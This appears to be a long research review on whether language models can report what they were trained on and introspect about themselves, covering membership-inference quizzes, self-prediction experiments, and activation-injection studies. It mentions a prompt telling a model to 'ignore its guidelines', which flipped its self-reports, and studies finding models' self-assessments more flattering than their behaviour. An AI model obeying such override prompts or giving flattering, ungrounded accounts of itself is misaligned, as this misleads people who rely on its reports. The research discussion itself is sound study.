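Haiku's answers look better, but someone who had never opened any of these books could have given most of them. An untranslated alchemical treatise from 1621 probably isn't in a training corpus, while a classic with several English translations probably is. The library had already used this reasoning to estimate a prior probability that a model had been trained on each work, based on a search of twelve catalogues for translations and editions. It then updated the prior with the models' answers. The prior alone agreed with the final verdict on 88 per cent of books.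 Some of that agreement is automatic, since the prior is part of the verdict, but the models' answers changed the outcome for only about one book in eight.

Nobody can tell whether those changes were corrections, because neither company publishes its training data. The lack of published data also weakens the case for Haiku. Source Library calls Haiku's "no" reliable on books known to be obscure, so Source Library is judging the answers by obscurity, which is itself a familiarity cue. By that standard, a model that had trained on a full transcription of an obscure book and correctly said so would be counted as wrong.

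The note distinguishes between a model having seen the library's own file, which is one particular scan or transcription, and having seen the work in any form, such as a translation or a scholar's citation. The survey is presented as measuring only the second. It classifies about 21 per cent of the collection as confidently in the training data in this sense, and about 43 per cent as confidently outside it.

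To check whether a model that recognises a work also remembers the library's file of it, the library tested ten books it had labelled "in training" and ten it had not. It gave a model 80 characters from its file of each book and compared the model's continuation with the next 300 characters. The overlap score, which depends on the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, averaged 0.099 for the "in training" books and 0.084 for the others. With only ten books in each group, a gap this small could easily be chance. The result doesn't show that the files were missing from the training data either, since models can't reproduce most of what they train on.

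An open model such as OLMo 2 would allow a better survey. An experimenter could use pairs of equally obscure books, with only one book in each pair included in full in the training corpus, and add invented titles to detect a model that answers yes to everything.

### How training shapes the answer

Haiku and Gemini may differ less in what their weights contain than in how readily they answer yes. In signal detection terms, Gemini's threshold for answering yes is so low that nearly every title exceeds it. Its answers would then reveal almost nothing about which books it was trained on, even if some signal inside the model perfectly separated seen books from unseen ones. Someone with access to the token probabilities could recover part of such a signal by comparing the probability of "yes" across titles.

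Much of a model's readiness to say yes or no comes from the later stages of its training. After pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text, developers train it on sample dialogues between a user and an assistant, and then on pairs of answers with one marked as better. Šekrst (2026) traced models' statements about themselves through these stages in *Who Put the I in AI?*. The statements concerned consciousness, not training data, but their origins are relevant to anything a model says about itself. Šekrst counted stock phrases in two pretraining corpora, the Pile and Dolma (a stand-in for OLMo 2's corpus), and in the material OLMo 2's developers used after pretraining.

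| Occurrences per billion tokens | The Pile | Dolma | Sample dialogues | Preference pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "as an AI language model" | 0 | 0.28 | 2,664 | 4,907 |
| "I don't have access" | 72 | 100 | 729 | 1,489 |
| "I don't have time" | 226 | 366 | 106 | 165 |

The first phrase never occurs in the 383 billion tokens of the Pile, but it is very common throughout the later material. The model's predictions also changed. Before training on the sample dialogues, OLMo 2 1B, given a fixed set of options, completed "As an AI language model, I don't have" with "access" 96 per cent of the time and almost never with "feelings". Afterwards, it chose "access", "feelings" and "opinions" between 24 and 30 per cent of the time each.

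A model that says "I don't have access to my training data" may be repeating a formula from its sample dialogues. The statement could be true and still be ungrounded in Lindsey's sense. Šekrst argues that a report is evidence for a state only if the state helped to produce it, and that this rules out trained denials as well as trained claims. Human raters can't see whether a model is conscious, so their ratings can't train its answers to depend on whether it is. The developer does have the training corpus, though, and could check whether it contains a given text. Unless someone checks, raters can judge a disclaimer or a confident yes only by how it sounds.

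Models also tend to give the answer a prompt suggests. When Šekrst asked the finished OLMo 2 1B assistant plainly whether it was conscious, it said no in 23 of 25 answers. When the prompt told it to ignore its guidelines, it said yes in 19 of 25. A request for one word without hedging still produced nine yeses, though it didn't hint at the desired answer. In a larger set of direct questions about inner life, removing the hidden markers that show whose turn it is to speak raised the share of answers that claimed one from 8 to 32 per cent.

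If leading questions sway answers about training data just as easily, an author who asks "You were trained on my novel, weren't you?" will learn very little from a yes. An experiment can still be informative despite some of this bias. If a leading question increases a model's tendency to say yes equally for every text, the model will still say yes more often to texts from its training data, provided it already did so without the leading question.

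Models can also be trained to answer "unsure." Šekrst notes that Anthropic, in its published constitution, asks its models to remain uncertain about their own consciousness, whereas OLMo 2, which had no such instruction, hedged in only 12 of 1,250 answers. Haiku's caution about rare books could come from a similar general habit. We can't tell from the study, because its models have between 410 million and 1.4 billion weights, and commercial assistants are much larger and receive far more of this later training.

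### Choosing the author's wording

A multiple-choice question avoids the threshold problem because the model has to pick an answer. *DE-COP* (Duarte, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) shows a model a passage from a book along with three paraphrases by Anthropic's Claude 2, and asks which version is the original. Because models favour certain positions in a list, *DE-COP* repeats each question 24 times, once for every order of the four options. A book's score is the share of correct answers over all its passages, of which there are about 34 per book on average. *DE-COP* compares this score with the scores of books from 2023 or later, which the models couldn't have trained on.

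In a four-option quiz on passages from older books, mostly best-sellers, ChatGPT chose the original passage 72 per cent of the time and Claude 2.1 chose it 73 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. When given only the first 32 tokens of a passage, ChatGPT continued it correctly 1 per cent of the time and Claude 2.1 did so 8 per cent of the time. For five models with available token probabilities, the quiz separated older books from new ones with an average AUC of 0.921, compared with 0.820 for perplexity and 0.840 for Min-K%.

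The quiz outscores the perplexity test in these figures, but it gives the model three altered copies of the passage to compare, while the perplexity test uses only the original. The figures therefore don't establish that a model's own choices beat an observer who can compute its loss. The strongest rival method, which averages 0.900, also uses an altered copy, comparing a passage's perplexity with that of the same passage in lower case. On GPT-3 it beat the quiz by 0.957 to 0.863, although the quiz covered only 70 of the 165 books there. In a fairer comparison, the observer would compute the loss on all four versions and choose the lowest. This requires processing about as much text as one of the 24 quiz questions, so under Song and colleagues' definition, the quiz would have to beat this method to show privileged access.

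The quiz also assumes that a model has no reason to choose the original unless it has seen it. Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025) tested this assumption directly in *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data*. They gave the quiz to three OpenAI models, using 13,962 paragraphs from 34 technical books published by O'Reilly Media, along with paraphrases written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Part of each book is free online and the rest is behind a paywall. The AUC here measures how well a model's quiz scores distinguish books published before its training data ends from books published later.

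| Model | Original chosen, books from after training | AUC, free text | AUC, paywalled text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 31% | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 57% | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 0.64 | 0.82 |

GPT-4o picked the author's wording 78 per cent of the time in books published after its training data ended. It may have identified which version a person wrote, or favoured the author's words as a better fit, as models did with the altered sentences in Nik Khah's study. A model can therefore score high on the quiz without having seen the text. Rosenblat and colleagues warn that when a model picks the original in more than 96 per cent of unseen paragraphs, exposure may not raise its score enough to detect.

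The evidence of exposure is therefore the gap between older and newer books. For GPT-4o and paywalled text, that gap gives the AUC of 0.82, and Rosenblat and colleagues conclude from it that OpenAI probably trained the model on paywalled books.

A passage's age could explain some of the gap by making the original easier to spot among the four options, for instance if old-fashioned prose stands out beside a modern paraphrase. Age can't directly identify the original, because all four options come from the same passage. When Duarte and colleagues gave the quiz to ten people, they chose correctly only 34 per cent of the time and did worse on the older books. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because some of the ten weren't native English speakers and a model may detect differences in style that people miss.

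Rosenblat and colleagues use GPT-4o Mini to control for dates. Its training data ended at the same time as GPT-4o's, so if changes in language had produced the gap, the smaller model should have shown one too, but it didn't. However, GPT-4o Mini was also much worse at recognising unseen originals, so it may be worse at detecting differences in style, including those that date a text.

The more serious weakness is the small sample. Only five of the books came out after GPT-4o's training data ended, and parts of two of them had been available earlier. The confidence interval for the 0.82 runs from 0.60 to 0.96. GPT-4o also did better on paywalled text than on free text, which is odd because free text is more likely to have been copied around the web. Rosenblat and colleagues suggest that the free parts are more formulaic and so harder to remember. One of the three researchers, Tim O'Reilly,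 founded the publisher whose books they tested, so he has an interest in the result.

Duarte and colleagues found that Claude 2.1's AUC fell from 0.948 to 0.884 when ChatGPT wrote the paraphrases instead of Claude 2. They think this may be because a model recognises text it generated. They also acknowledge that quotations and discussions of best-sellers elsewhere on the web may have raised the scores.

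Both studies average over many passages from a book, and single passages are much harder to classify. *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models* (2025) gave GPT-3.5 the quiz on 600 separate passages from BookMIA, asking which option was "verbatim from your training data". Of the passages the test classified as training data, 58 per cent actually were, and it identified 63 per cent of all the training passages. Guessing on an evenly divided set would get 50 per cent right.

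A quiz could avoid the preference for good writing if the version in the training data were chosen at random. An experimenter could have several versions of a new passage written in the same way, publish one at random and later ask a model to choose among them. The random numbers that Zhang and colleagues propose work on the same principle, because no number is better written than another.

### Questioning a model about a person

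Zhu and Yang (2026), in *Have You Ever Seen Them?*, borrow techniques from police interviews to find out whether a model's training data contained information about a person or an organisation. They give the model a name and a list of clues, ask who or what this is, and repeat the question in different ways to see whether the answers agree. They don't ask the model what it has seen, although the title suggests they do.

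The test repeats the question in five ways: varying the sampling temperature, shuffling the clues about a person or organisation, giving different selections of them, revealing them one at a time, or replacing one with a false clue. A second program scores how similar the answers are in meaning, and a classifier trained on known cases uses the scores to predict whether the person or organisation was in the training data.

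For their main dataset, Zhu and Yang took 1,000 people and 1,000 organisations with Wikipedia pages in RedPajama, the public corpus the tested models trained on. The clues are the first 20 names, places, dates and similar items on a person's page, or the first 25 for an organisation. To invent people who weren't in the corpus, they joined half of one real name to half of another and took each clue from a different, randomly chosen page. They invented organisations the same way.

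With OpenLLaMA 7B, the best strategy had an AUC of 0.970 for people, compared with 0.800 for the best of the adapted existing tests. For organisations, the figures were 0.892 and 0.708. Shuffling the clues worked best for people, and revealing them one at a time worked least well.

The clues may explain these high scores. If the clues were Vienna, a conservatory, Johannes Brahms and 1875, for example, a model that had not been trained on the name could still answer "an Austrian composer" every time, whatever the order of the clues. If they were a Brazilian river, a baseball team, a medieval bishop and 1987, its guesses would vary. In both cases, the agreement among the answers depends on whether the clues belong together, which anyone can judge from the list.

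One of the tested models, Qwen2.5 72B, made this judgement explicitly, often remarking that the clues for a made-up person looked like "a random assortment of names and dates". Zhu and Yang treat the remark as a kind of introspection, but it describes the clues in the prompt, not the model's memory. They also found that the test worked better as they added clues, up to about 20 for people, and suggest that more clues activate more of the model's memory. More clues would also make it easier to tell whether they fit together. A better comparison would use people who are missing from the training data but have coherent biographies.

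Zhu and Yang offer a proof that no questioning can get a model to produce information about someone absent from its training data. They assume that the model never correctly guesses a fact about such a person, so the proof does not cover the composer example.

Even a perfect version of this test would show only that a model knows about a person. Zhu and Yang count someone as a member if any related information was in the training data, and a model could have learned that information from one page or from thousands. A consistent account of a general's career doesn't show whether a particular biography was in the corpus. The conclusion about training also comes from an outside classifier, not from the model's own statements.

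### Text that the model can reread

In *Membership Inference Attacks Against In-Context Learning*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2024) ask a model directly, "Have you seen this sentence before?", but they are asking about sentences in its prompt rather than its training data. Companies often adapt a model to a task by placing a few worked examples, usually no more than eight, in a hidden prompt, and someone may want to know whether their own data is among them. In the simplest test, a yes counts as evidence that the sentence is in the prompt.

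Researchers have also tried less direct methods. In one, they give the model the first three words of a sentence and check whether it completes the rest. In another, they insist on a wrong answer to an example and count how many repetitions it takes before the model adopts the mistake. On two datasets, the second method scored more than 95 per cent against one of Meta's LLaMA models, on a scale where 0 is chance.

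Wen and colleagues caution that calling these examples "training data" might be misleading, because they don't change the model's weights. The model can reread the hidden sentence, just as it can reread the word list in Chauvet's single prompt, a passage that a user pasted earlier in a chat, or a page that a search tool fetched.

An experiment that tests whether a model remembers texts from its training needs to ask about each text in a fresh conversation, with no search tool. Source Library sent its questions in batches of 28 books. A model answering about Drebbel's treatise was also given 27 other titles, and could have judged how obscure the treatise was partly by comparing it with them.

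## Whether models predict themselves better than other models do

A model's answer about a rare book is evidence of memory only if others couldn't have guessed it from the title. The most direct check is to have a second model answer for the first. Researchers have often made this comparison, but mostly with questions about how a model behaves or what happens inside it, not about its training data.

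Success at predicting its own behaviour wouldn't show that a model can recognise what it trained on, because it can produce the behaviour again when asked, whereas its encounter with a training text is over. The experiments address the more basic question of whether a model's answers about itself ever depend on something that a well-informed second model lacks. One of them also tests whether a model's answers follow its own string probabilities, the main familiarity cue.

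### Self-trained and cross-trained models

Binder and colleagues introduced the standard version of the comparison in 2024. They ask a model a hypothetical question, such as what the second character of its response would be if asked to complete "Near the summits of Mount". In a separate conversation, they give the same model the bare prompt. If it writes "Fuji", the right answer to the hypothetical question was "u". They also ask whether the model would reply with an even or an odd number, or whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. The model has to answer these questions without writing out any reasoning.

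Before fine-tuning, models predicted their own behaviour about as well as someone who always guesses the most common answer. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on questions about its own behaviour raised its accuracy from 32.6 to 49.4 per cent on sets of prompts it hadn't trained on.

That rise could come from general patterns in the examples, which any model could learn. So Binder and colleagues fine-tuned a second model on the same number and mix of examples of the first model's behaviour, then had both models predict the first model's behaviour on new prompts.

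| Model to predict | Accuracy of the model itself | Accuracy of the cross-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Llama predicted itself 17 points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted it. A difference in ability can't explain this gap, because GPT-4o is the more capable model. A shortage of examples doesn't explain it either, because GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2 per cent after about 10,000 examples. The older GPT-3.5 predicted itself only 0.8 points more accurately than other models did.

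The training examples gave only the model's most likely answer, but self-trained models also learned how likely that answer was. If a model asked to continue a list of animals writes "cat" 60 per cent of the time, "bear" 30 per cent and "bat" 10 per cent, it should predict "a" as the second character of its answer 70 per cent of the time. On a task of this kind, self-training cut the average error in the predicted percentages from 23.0 to 8.7, while cross-training cut it only to 21.3.

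Binder and colleagues also changed a model's behaviour to see whether its predictions would change too. They fine-tuned the self-trained GPT-4o on 1,000 responses by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, none of them to hypothetical questions, and this also altered its responses to other prompts. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 per cent, so the model wasn't just reciting a description of itself that it had learned earlier.

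Binder and colleagues suspect that the model simulates itself by working out its response internally as far as "Fuji" and then reading off the second letter. This would explain why the method fails for long responses, which a model can't work out in a single pass through the network. Models did no better than guessing the most common answer when predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of the main character in a story, or the length of a response. They also had no advantage in predicting whether they would change an answer when asked "Are you sure?". Llama 70B predicted this about itself with 74.5 per cent accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5 per cent.

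Self-simulation would help little with questions about training data. At best, a model could use it to judge whether it would continue a passage word for word, and models can't continue most of their training texts that way.

The 17-point gap is also an advantage only over another model. An outsider who can query Llama can give it the bare prompt and read the response, which takes no more computation than asking the hypothetical question. Under the compute-based definition of privileged access, that outsider would do better than Llama.

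### A model is most like itself

A model could predict its own responses better than other models do without using any information about itself. It might answer each hypothetical question by working out a sensible response to the prompt. Its predictions would then tend to be right, because it would use the same standard for a sensible response when answering the prompt directly. A model with a different standard would predict those responses less accurately, but one with nearly the same standard would do almost as well.

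Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) raise this objection in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* and test it with closely related models. They compare 21 open models with 1.5 billion to 405 billion weights, including copies of OLMo 2 that differ only in the random seed. If a model has special access to itself, its answers should match its own internal preferences better than they match those of a nearly identical copy.

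They measured these preferences with string probabilities. For two sentences $S_1$ and $S_2$ that differ in one detail, such as a correct and an incorrect verb ending, a model's direct preference is

$$\Delta\text{Direct} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2).$$

They then asked the model which sentence was better English, or whether each one was acceptable, and measured a second preference, $\Delta\text{Meta}$, which is how strongly the model preferred the answer that favoured $S_1$. For choices between two sentences, they averaged $\Delta\text{Meta}$ over both sentence orders. For every pair of models $A$ and $B$, including each model paired with itself, they computed the correlation between $A$'s answers and $B$'s probabilities across all the sentence pairs.

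In a hypothetical example, a model's answers might have a correlation of 0.20 with its own probabilities and 0.10 with those of an unrelated model. This difference would not be good evidence of self-knowledge if the answers also had a correlation of 0.20 with the probabilities of a very similar model.

All the models Song, Mahowald and Hu tested judged grammar better than chance, both in their answers and in the probabilities they assigned, so they understood the questions. But on the 294 sentence pairs on which the models did not all agree, the correlation between answers and probabilities never exceeded 0.25, even within a single model. A model's answers correlated with its own probabilities no better than with those of a nearly identical model, a version with or without chat training, or another model in its family. The correlation was significantly lower only with unrelated models, by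 0.03. After the researchers adjusted for how similar the models' probabilities were, a model's answers matched its own probabilities slightly less well than expected.

A second experiment asked models which of two words better continued a text. Some of the texts were random sequences of words, which have no correct continuation that could lead two models to agree. On these texts too, a model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than other models' answers did.

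The log probability of a sentence with $n$ tokens is $-n$ times its loss, so for two sentences of equal length, $\Delta\text{Direct}$ is $n$ times the difference in loss. If a model mistakes ease of prediction for memory, its loss must influence its answers. In these experiments, a model's answers followed its own loss no more closely than they followed a near-twin model's loss.

The result doesn't rule out such an influence on questions about memory. The models had to judge grammar and word choice, and a good judge of grammar should sometimes ignore probability, since a correct sentence with a rare word can be less probable than an incorrect one with common words. Nobody asked the models which sentence they found easier to predict or which they had seen. They also had no training in reporting on themselves, and Binder and colleagues' models did poorly before such training too. The correlations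 were so low overall that a small advantage for a model predicting itself would have been hard to detect.

*Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (Pasternak, 2026) found that newer models' answers can also disagree with the probabilities they assign. The test used 282 pairs of sentences that differ in which word is stressed. After the question "Who did Phil give a book to?", for example, "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is a good answer and "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is not. All 17 models tended to give the better sentence a higher probability. Smaller models did worse when asked to choose between the sentences, but some of the larger Gemma 4 models did much better that way.

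Pasternak attributes this to models rarely writing stressed words unprompted, which makes both sentences improbable and obscures the difference between them. The gap between the methods tended to grow when random symbols such as "$:#" marked the stress. Pasternak didn't compare models with one another, so the study provides no evidence about privileged access. It does suggest that a capable model can judge a sentence well on grounds other than its probability. If such a model answers that it has seen a text, the text's fame or subject may have influenced the answer more than its low loss did.

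### Guessing one's own temperature

In the experiment on sampling temperature, Song and colleagues asked four models from OpenAI and Google to write a sentence and then say whether their temperature was high or low. They varied both the temperature, from 0 to 2, and the request, which was for a factual sentence, a "crazy" one or just a sentence, about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game).

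Every model nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a crazy sentence and a low one after writing a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. Three of the four also reported a high temperature more often after writing about an imaginary creature than after writing about an elephant. The models appear to have inferred the temperature from how creative the sentence was.

Song and colleagues then asked models to guess the temperature used to generate a sentence. A model judged either a sentence it had just written, one of its own sentences in a separate conversation, or a sentence written by another model. Models did no better than chance in any of these cases, and they guessed their own temperature no more accurately than another model's.

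Temperature is a hard test because the software applies it after the network has computed its probabilities, so the network can only infer it from the words that come out. But a high temperature makes a model write words it had given a low probability, so the sentence has a high loss. A model with a running estimate of its own loss could have used that as a clue. Instead, the style of the sentence determined the answer, much as the fame of a book might determine whether a model claims to have read it.

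### Reading one's own activations

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave models more help than earlier experiments had, by training them to describe features. A feature is a direction in a network's activations that responds to a particular kind of input. For example, a feature that is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris" could be described as "city names". They took features from Llama 3.1 8B, inserted each one into an explainer model's prompt as if it were a word, and trained the explainer to produce the description. Another language model then scored the explainer's descriptions of new features from 0 to 100.

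| Explainer of Llama 3.1 8B's features | Score |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B itself | 76.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, its predecessor | 77.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with chat training | 77.1 |
| Qwen3 8B, from another family | 70.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, a much larger relative | 63.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, with its activations matched to the smaller model's | 74.1 |
| No explainer, just the description of the most similar known feature | 58.5 |

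Li and colleagues interpret the advantage over Qwen and the 70B model as privileged access. But the predecessor did as well as the model itself, as the similarity objection predicts. They also found that explainers did better the more their activations resembled the target's. The 70B model gained ten points when its training started from a translation between the two models' activations. An explainer seems to need familiarity with how the target represents the feature internally, which a closely related model also has.

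Two other tasks in the paper produced larger gaps. In one, Li and colleagues copied an activation from a sentence such as "Rome is the capital of" into the model's processing of "Paris is the capital of", and the explainer had to predict the model's output. Qwen3 8B predicted its own output exactly 64.0 per cent of the time, while Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the same task, predicted Qwen's output 54.1 per cent of the time. In the other, the model answered a multiple-choice question that came with a hint such as "Hint: B", and the explainer had to predict its answer without the hint. Qwen scored 83.4 per cent and Llama 58.1. Without training, Qwen scored below 10 per cent on both tasks. Llama is from a different model family, so these gaps may also reflect how similar the explainer is to the model it explains.

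### Explaining and predicting choices

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether a model's explanations of its choices contain information that another model couldn't supply. A model might judge whether a patient has heart disease and explain why. A separate predictor model then has to guess its verdict on a similar patient, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the predictor's errors that the explanation removes:

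$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}.$$

If an explanation raises accuracy from 80 to 86 per cent, the gain is 0.06/0.20, or 30 per cent.

To test for privileged access, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations did better in all five families they tested, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For OpenAI's GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9 per cent with the model's own explanations and 31.7 per cent with the substitutes.

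Some of this advantage may come from reasoning that the models wrote before answering, which they could reread and the substitutes could not. The Gemma 3 models don't write such reasoning and still had an advantage, but it was the smallest of the five. Mayne and colleagues didn't test explanations from near-twins. A model that gives great weight to chest pain will tend to mention it, and so would a near-twin that weighs symptoms the same way.

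Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, found no advantage for models predicting themselves on a broader range of behaviour. Their software looks for odd responses in real conversations and edits the prompt to find the cause. For example, Gemma 3 27B misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the software renamed two variables from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

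Karvonen and colleagues turned thousands of such experiments into yes/no questions about whether an edit would change a model's behaviour. They trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B on questions about themselves and on questions about each other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other model predicted its own. In a related experiment, Qwen models trained on questions about themselves were nearly as accurate as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which had no special training and saw only the conversation and the proposed edit. The conversation therefore seems to contain most of the evidence the trained models used.

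In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked twelve models about their general tendencies. In one of the nine tests, a model estimated, for each of many school and university subjects, how often it would abandon a correct answer under pressure. Blandfort and Pawar then correlated its estimates with its measured behaviour.

| Source of the estimates | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
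|---|---|
| The model, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, asked about "capable AI agents in general" with the same questions | 0.28 |
| Average of what other models said about themselves | 0.35 |
| Average of how other models behaved | 0.53 |

An average of several models' answers has less random error than one model's answer, so comparing the 0.35 with the 0.24 isn't fair. On average, a model's answers had a correlation of 0.27 with its own behaviour and 0.25 with that of other models, which is a fairer comparison. Asking models about themselves instead of AI agents in general mainly made the answers more flattering. When models were given only a description, their estimates of how often they would do something harmful were 15 percentage points lower than their estimates for a generic agent.

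A model asked what it trained on may rely on general knowledge. To test whether it knows more, an experimenter could ask what language models in general have trained on and check whether those answers are just as accurate.

### Why the results differ

| Task | Rival | Advantage for the model itself |
|---|---|---|
| Property of a short response (Binder and colleagues) | Different model, same training | 13 to 17 points |
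| Giving in to "Are you sure?" (Binder and colleagues) | Different model, same training | None |
| String probabilities (Song, Mahowald and Hu) | Near-twin, no training | None |
| Describing features (Li and colleagues) | Different family, same training | 6 points |
| Describing features (Li and colleagues) | Predecessor, same training | None |
| Answer without a hint (Li and colleagues) | Different family, same training | 25 points |
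| Explaining a choice (Mayne and colleagues) | Different families, no training | 2 to 4 points |
| Effect of editing a prompt (Karvonen and colleagues) | Different family, same training | None |
| General tendencies (Blandfort and Pawar) | Other models, no training | Almost none |

In every case in the table where a model clearly predicted itself better than another model did, the two models differed substantially. The advantage disappeared in the two experiments that included a closely related model. The test in which Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour comes closest to an exception, because the changed model's predictions matched its new behaviour better than they matched the behaviour of the original, nearly identical model. But the comparison used only prompts on which the two models behaved differently, and a second copy with the same extra training might have predicted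 the new behaviour just as well.

Karvonen and colleagues' two models came from different families, so similarity can't explain why they found no advantage. The length of the response may matter. A model can work out a one-letter answer to a multiple-choice question in a single pass, so it can simulate what it would say without the hint. Karvonen and colleagues asked about behaviour in full written responses, and measured how often it occurred over many attempts. Blandfort and Pawar propose a similar explanation for their own results. Training can connect a property of one short response to an answer because the property exists somewhere in the pass that produces the response, whereas a tendency across hundreds of situations doesn't exist in any single pass. Response length doesn't account for "Are you sure?", where the responses could be short and the model still had no advantage.

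Questions about training data differ in the same way. If the passage is in the prompt, reading it could activate any trace of it in the weights, and the model might learn to report that trace. If someone asks which newspapers a model trained on, the prompt contains no passage to activate a trace, and the model is more likely to describe language models in general.

Lindsey thinks that when a model predicts itself better than other models do, it has real but limited privileged access. Each model has access to the abstractions it has learned, and other models have different ones. But Lindsey doesn't think this shows that a model is aware of its own processing, since it can use its abstractions without representing them as its own.

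In a test of access to training data, the near-twin should match the model in everything except exposure to the text in question. Copies of OLMo 2 that differ only in the random seed have seen the same texts, so a tie between them would show nothing. Banaei and colleagues made a suitable pair by inserting documents into one of two otherwise identical training runs. An experimenter could ask both models whether they had seen those documents and check whether the exposed model answered yes more often, although its lower loss on them might still explain the difference.

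### Planting a thought

Lindsey changed a model's activations and checked whether its answers changed too, whereas the experiments above compared a model's answers with an existing fact about it. To find the activation pattern for a word such as "dust", Lindsey recorded the model's activations when it was asked about dust and subtracted its average activations for other words. Lindsey then added this pattern to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation. In the prompt, Lindsey told the model that researchers might inject a thought, and asked whether it noticed one and what it was about.

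Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the study, detected and named the injected concept in about 20 per cent of trials at the most effective strength and layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the network. A trial counted only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, so it couldn't have detected the injection by reading its own output. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. The injections didn't make it answer yes more often to unrelated questions, which rules out a general bias towards answering yes.

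The model failed in the other 80 per cent of trials. With a weak injection, it usually detected nothing, and with a strong one it often started talking about the concept without recognising that anything was odd. For example, after an injection of "ocean", it denied noticing a thought and added that the ocean remained calm. When Lindsey didn't explain the experiment and simply asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual, only 2 of 50 answers suggested it had detected the concept. Models without chat training did no better than chance.

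Lindsey didn't compare the model with an outside observer. An observer who could read the activations and had the patterns for all the words would need very little computation to check which one had been added. The experiment therefore shows that an internal state can influence a report, but not that the model has better access to that state than anyone else.

An injected pattern is also abnormal, and a model might detect it as a disturbance without being able to report its ordinary states. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, point out that detecting anomalies is enough to pass many tests of this kind. They trained small models to report how active a particular unit in their own network was at a particular word. The reports were accurate on ordinary text. But when they replaced the unit's activity with a different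 value, the reports often didn't reflect the change, especially for units in later layers. The models had learned to infer the normal value from other signals, a shortcut the paper calls causal bypass. When the training included altered values, the reports matched the unit's actual activity much more closely.

Tang and colleagues require a model to report both natural and altered values correctly. The trace that a training text leaves in a model is a natural state, but Lindsey's test of injected thoughts covers only artificial states.

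### Words put in the model's mouth

Another of Lindsey's experiments is the closest parallel to source monitoring in people, because the model has to judge whether a word came from itself or from someone else. Lindsey asks the model to read a sentence and say which word comes to mind. He then replaces its response with a random word, such as "bread", and asks whether the model meant to say that word or said it by accident. Models usually answer, correctly, that it was an accident.

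Models could call "bread" an accident by rereading the sentence and seeing that the word is unrelated to it, as any reader could. To test whether they also had another way to tell, Lindsey added the pattern for "bread" to the model's activations while it read the sentence, before the word appeared in its response. Claude Opus 4.1 then often accepted "bread" as its own choice and made up a reason for it. Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, it called the word an accident less often with the injection than without it. Injecting a different word didn't have the same effect, and neither did injecting "bread" only after the word had appeared. The two Claude Opus 4 models showed the largest effect, and many of the others showed a smaller one.

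The method resembles experiments on fluency in people, in which psychologists show that a cue affects judgements by using it to cause mistakes. The model wrongly claimed the word as its own, which shows that its judgement depended partly on its earlier activations and not just on the text. These activations seem to have served as a record of what it was about to say. The injection worked best slightly more than halfway through the network, at a different layer from the one where Claude Opus 4.1 was best at noticing injected thoughts, so the two abilities probably use different mechanisms.

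The record lasts only as long as the conversation, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can remember where it learned something.

The injection experiment bears on whether a model has any access to its own loss. To decide whether it meant to say "bread", a model has to estimate how likely it was to say it, and the injection shows that this estimate uses a stored prediction. A model that made this estimate for every word of a passage in its prompt would have a running estimate of its loss.

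## Whether models know better than others which facts they have stored

A model that can name the capital of Burkina Faso must have learned it from its training data, unless it guessed. A model that knew it could answer the question would therefore know something about its training data. It wouldn't know much, because atlases, news reports and football results all mention Ouagadougou, and it could have learned the name from any of them.

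A wrong answer is even weaker evidence, because the model may still have trained on a text that contains the right one. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) distinguishes facts that a model has encoded from facts that it knows. A fact counts as encoded if the model can complete it when given the original source text up to that point. It counts as known if the model can also answer questions about it in various wordings. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) reports that different tasks use different sets of weights and that facts a model acquires on one task often fail to appear on another, so whether a model has "stored" a fact depends partly on how someone asks for it.

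A model's estimate of whether it can answer a question can be good without showing whether the answer comes from its weights or its prompt. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained models to estimate the probability that they would answer a question correctly. For "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?", a model with 52 billion weights gave 18 per cent. When the prompt also contained a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame, the estimate appropriately rose to 78 per cent.

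### Questions that are hard for everyone

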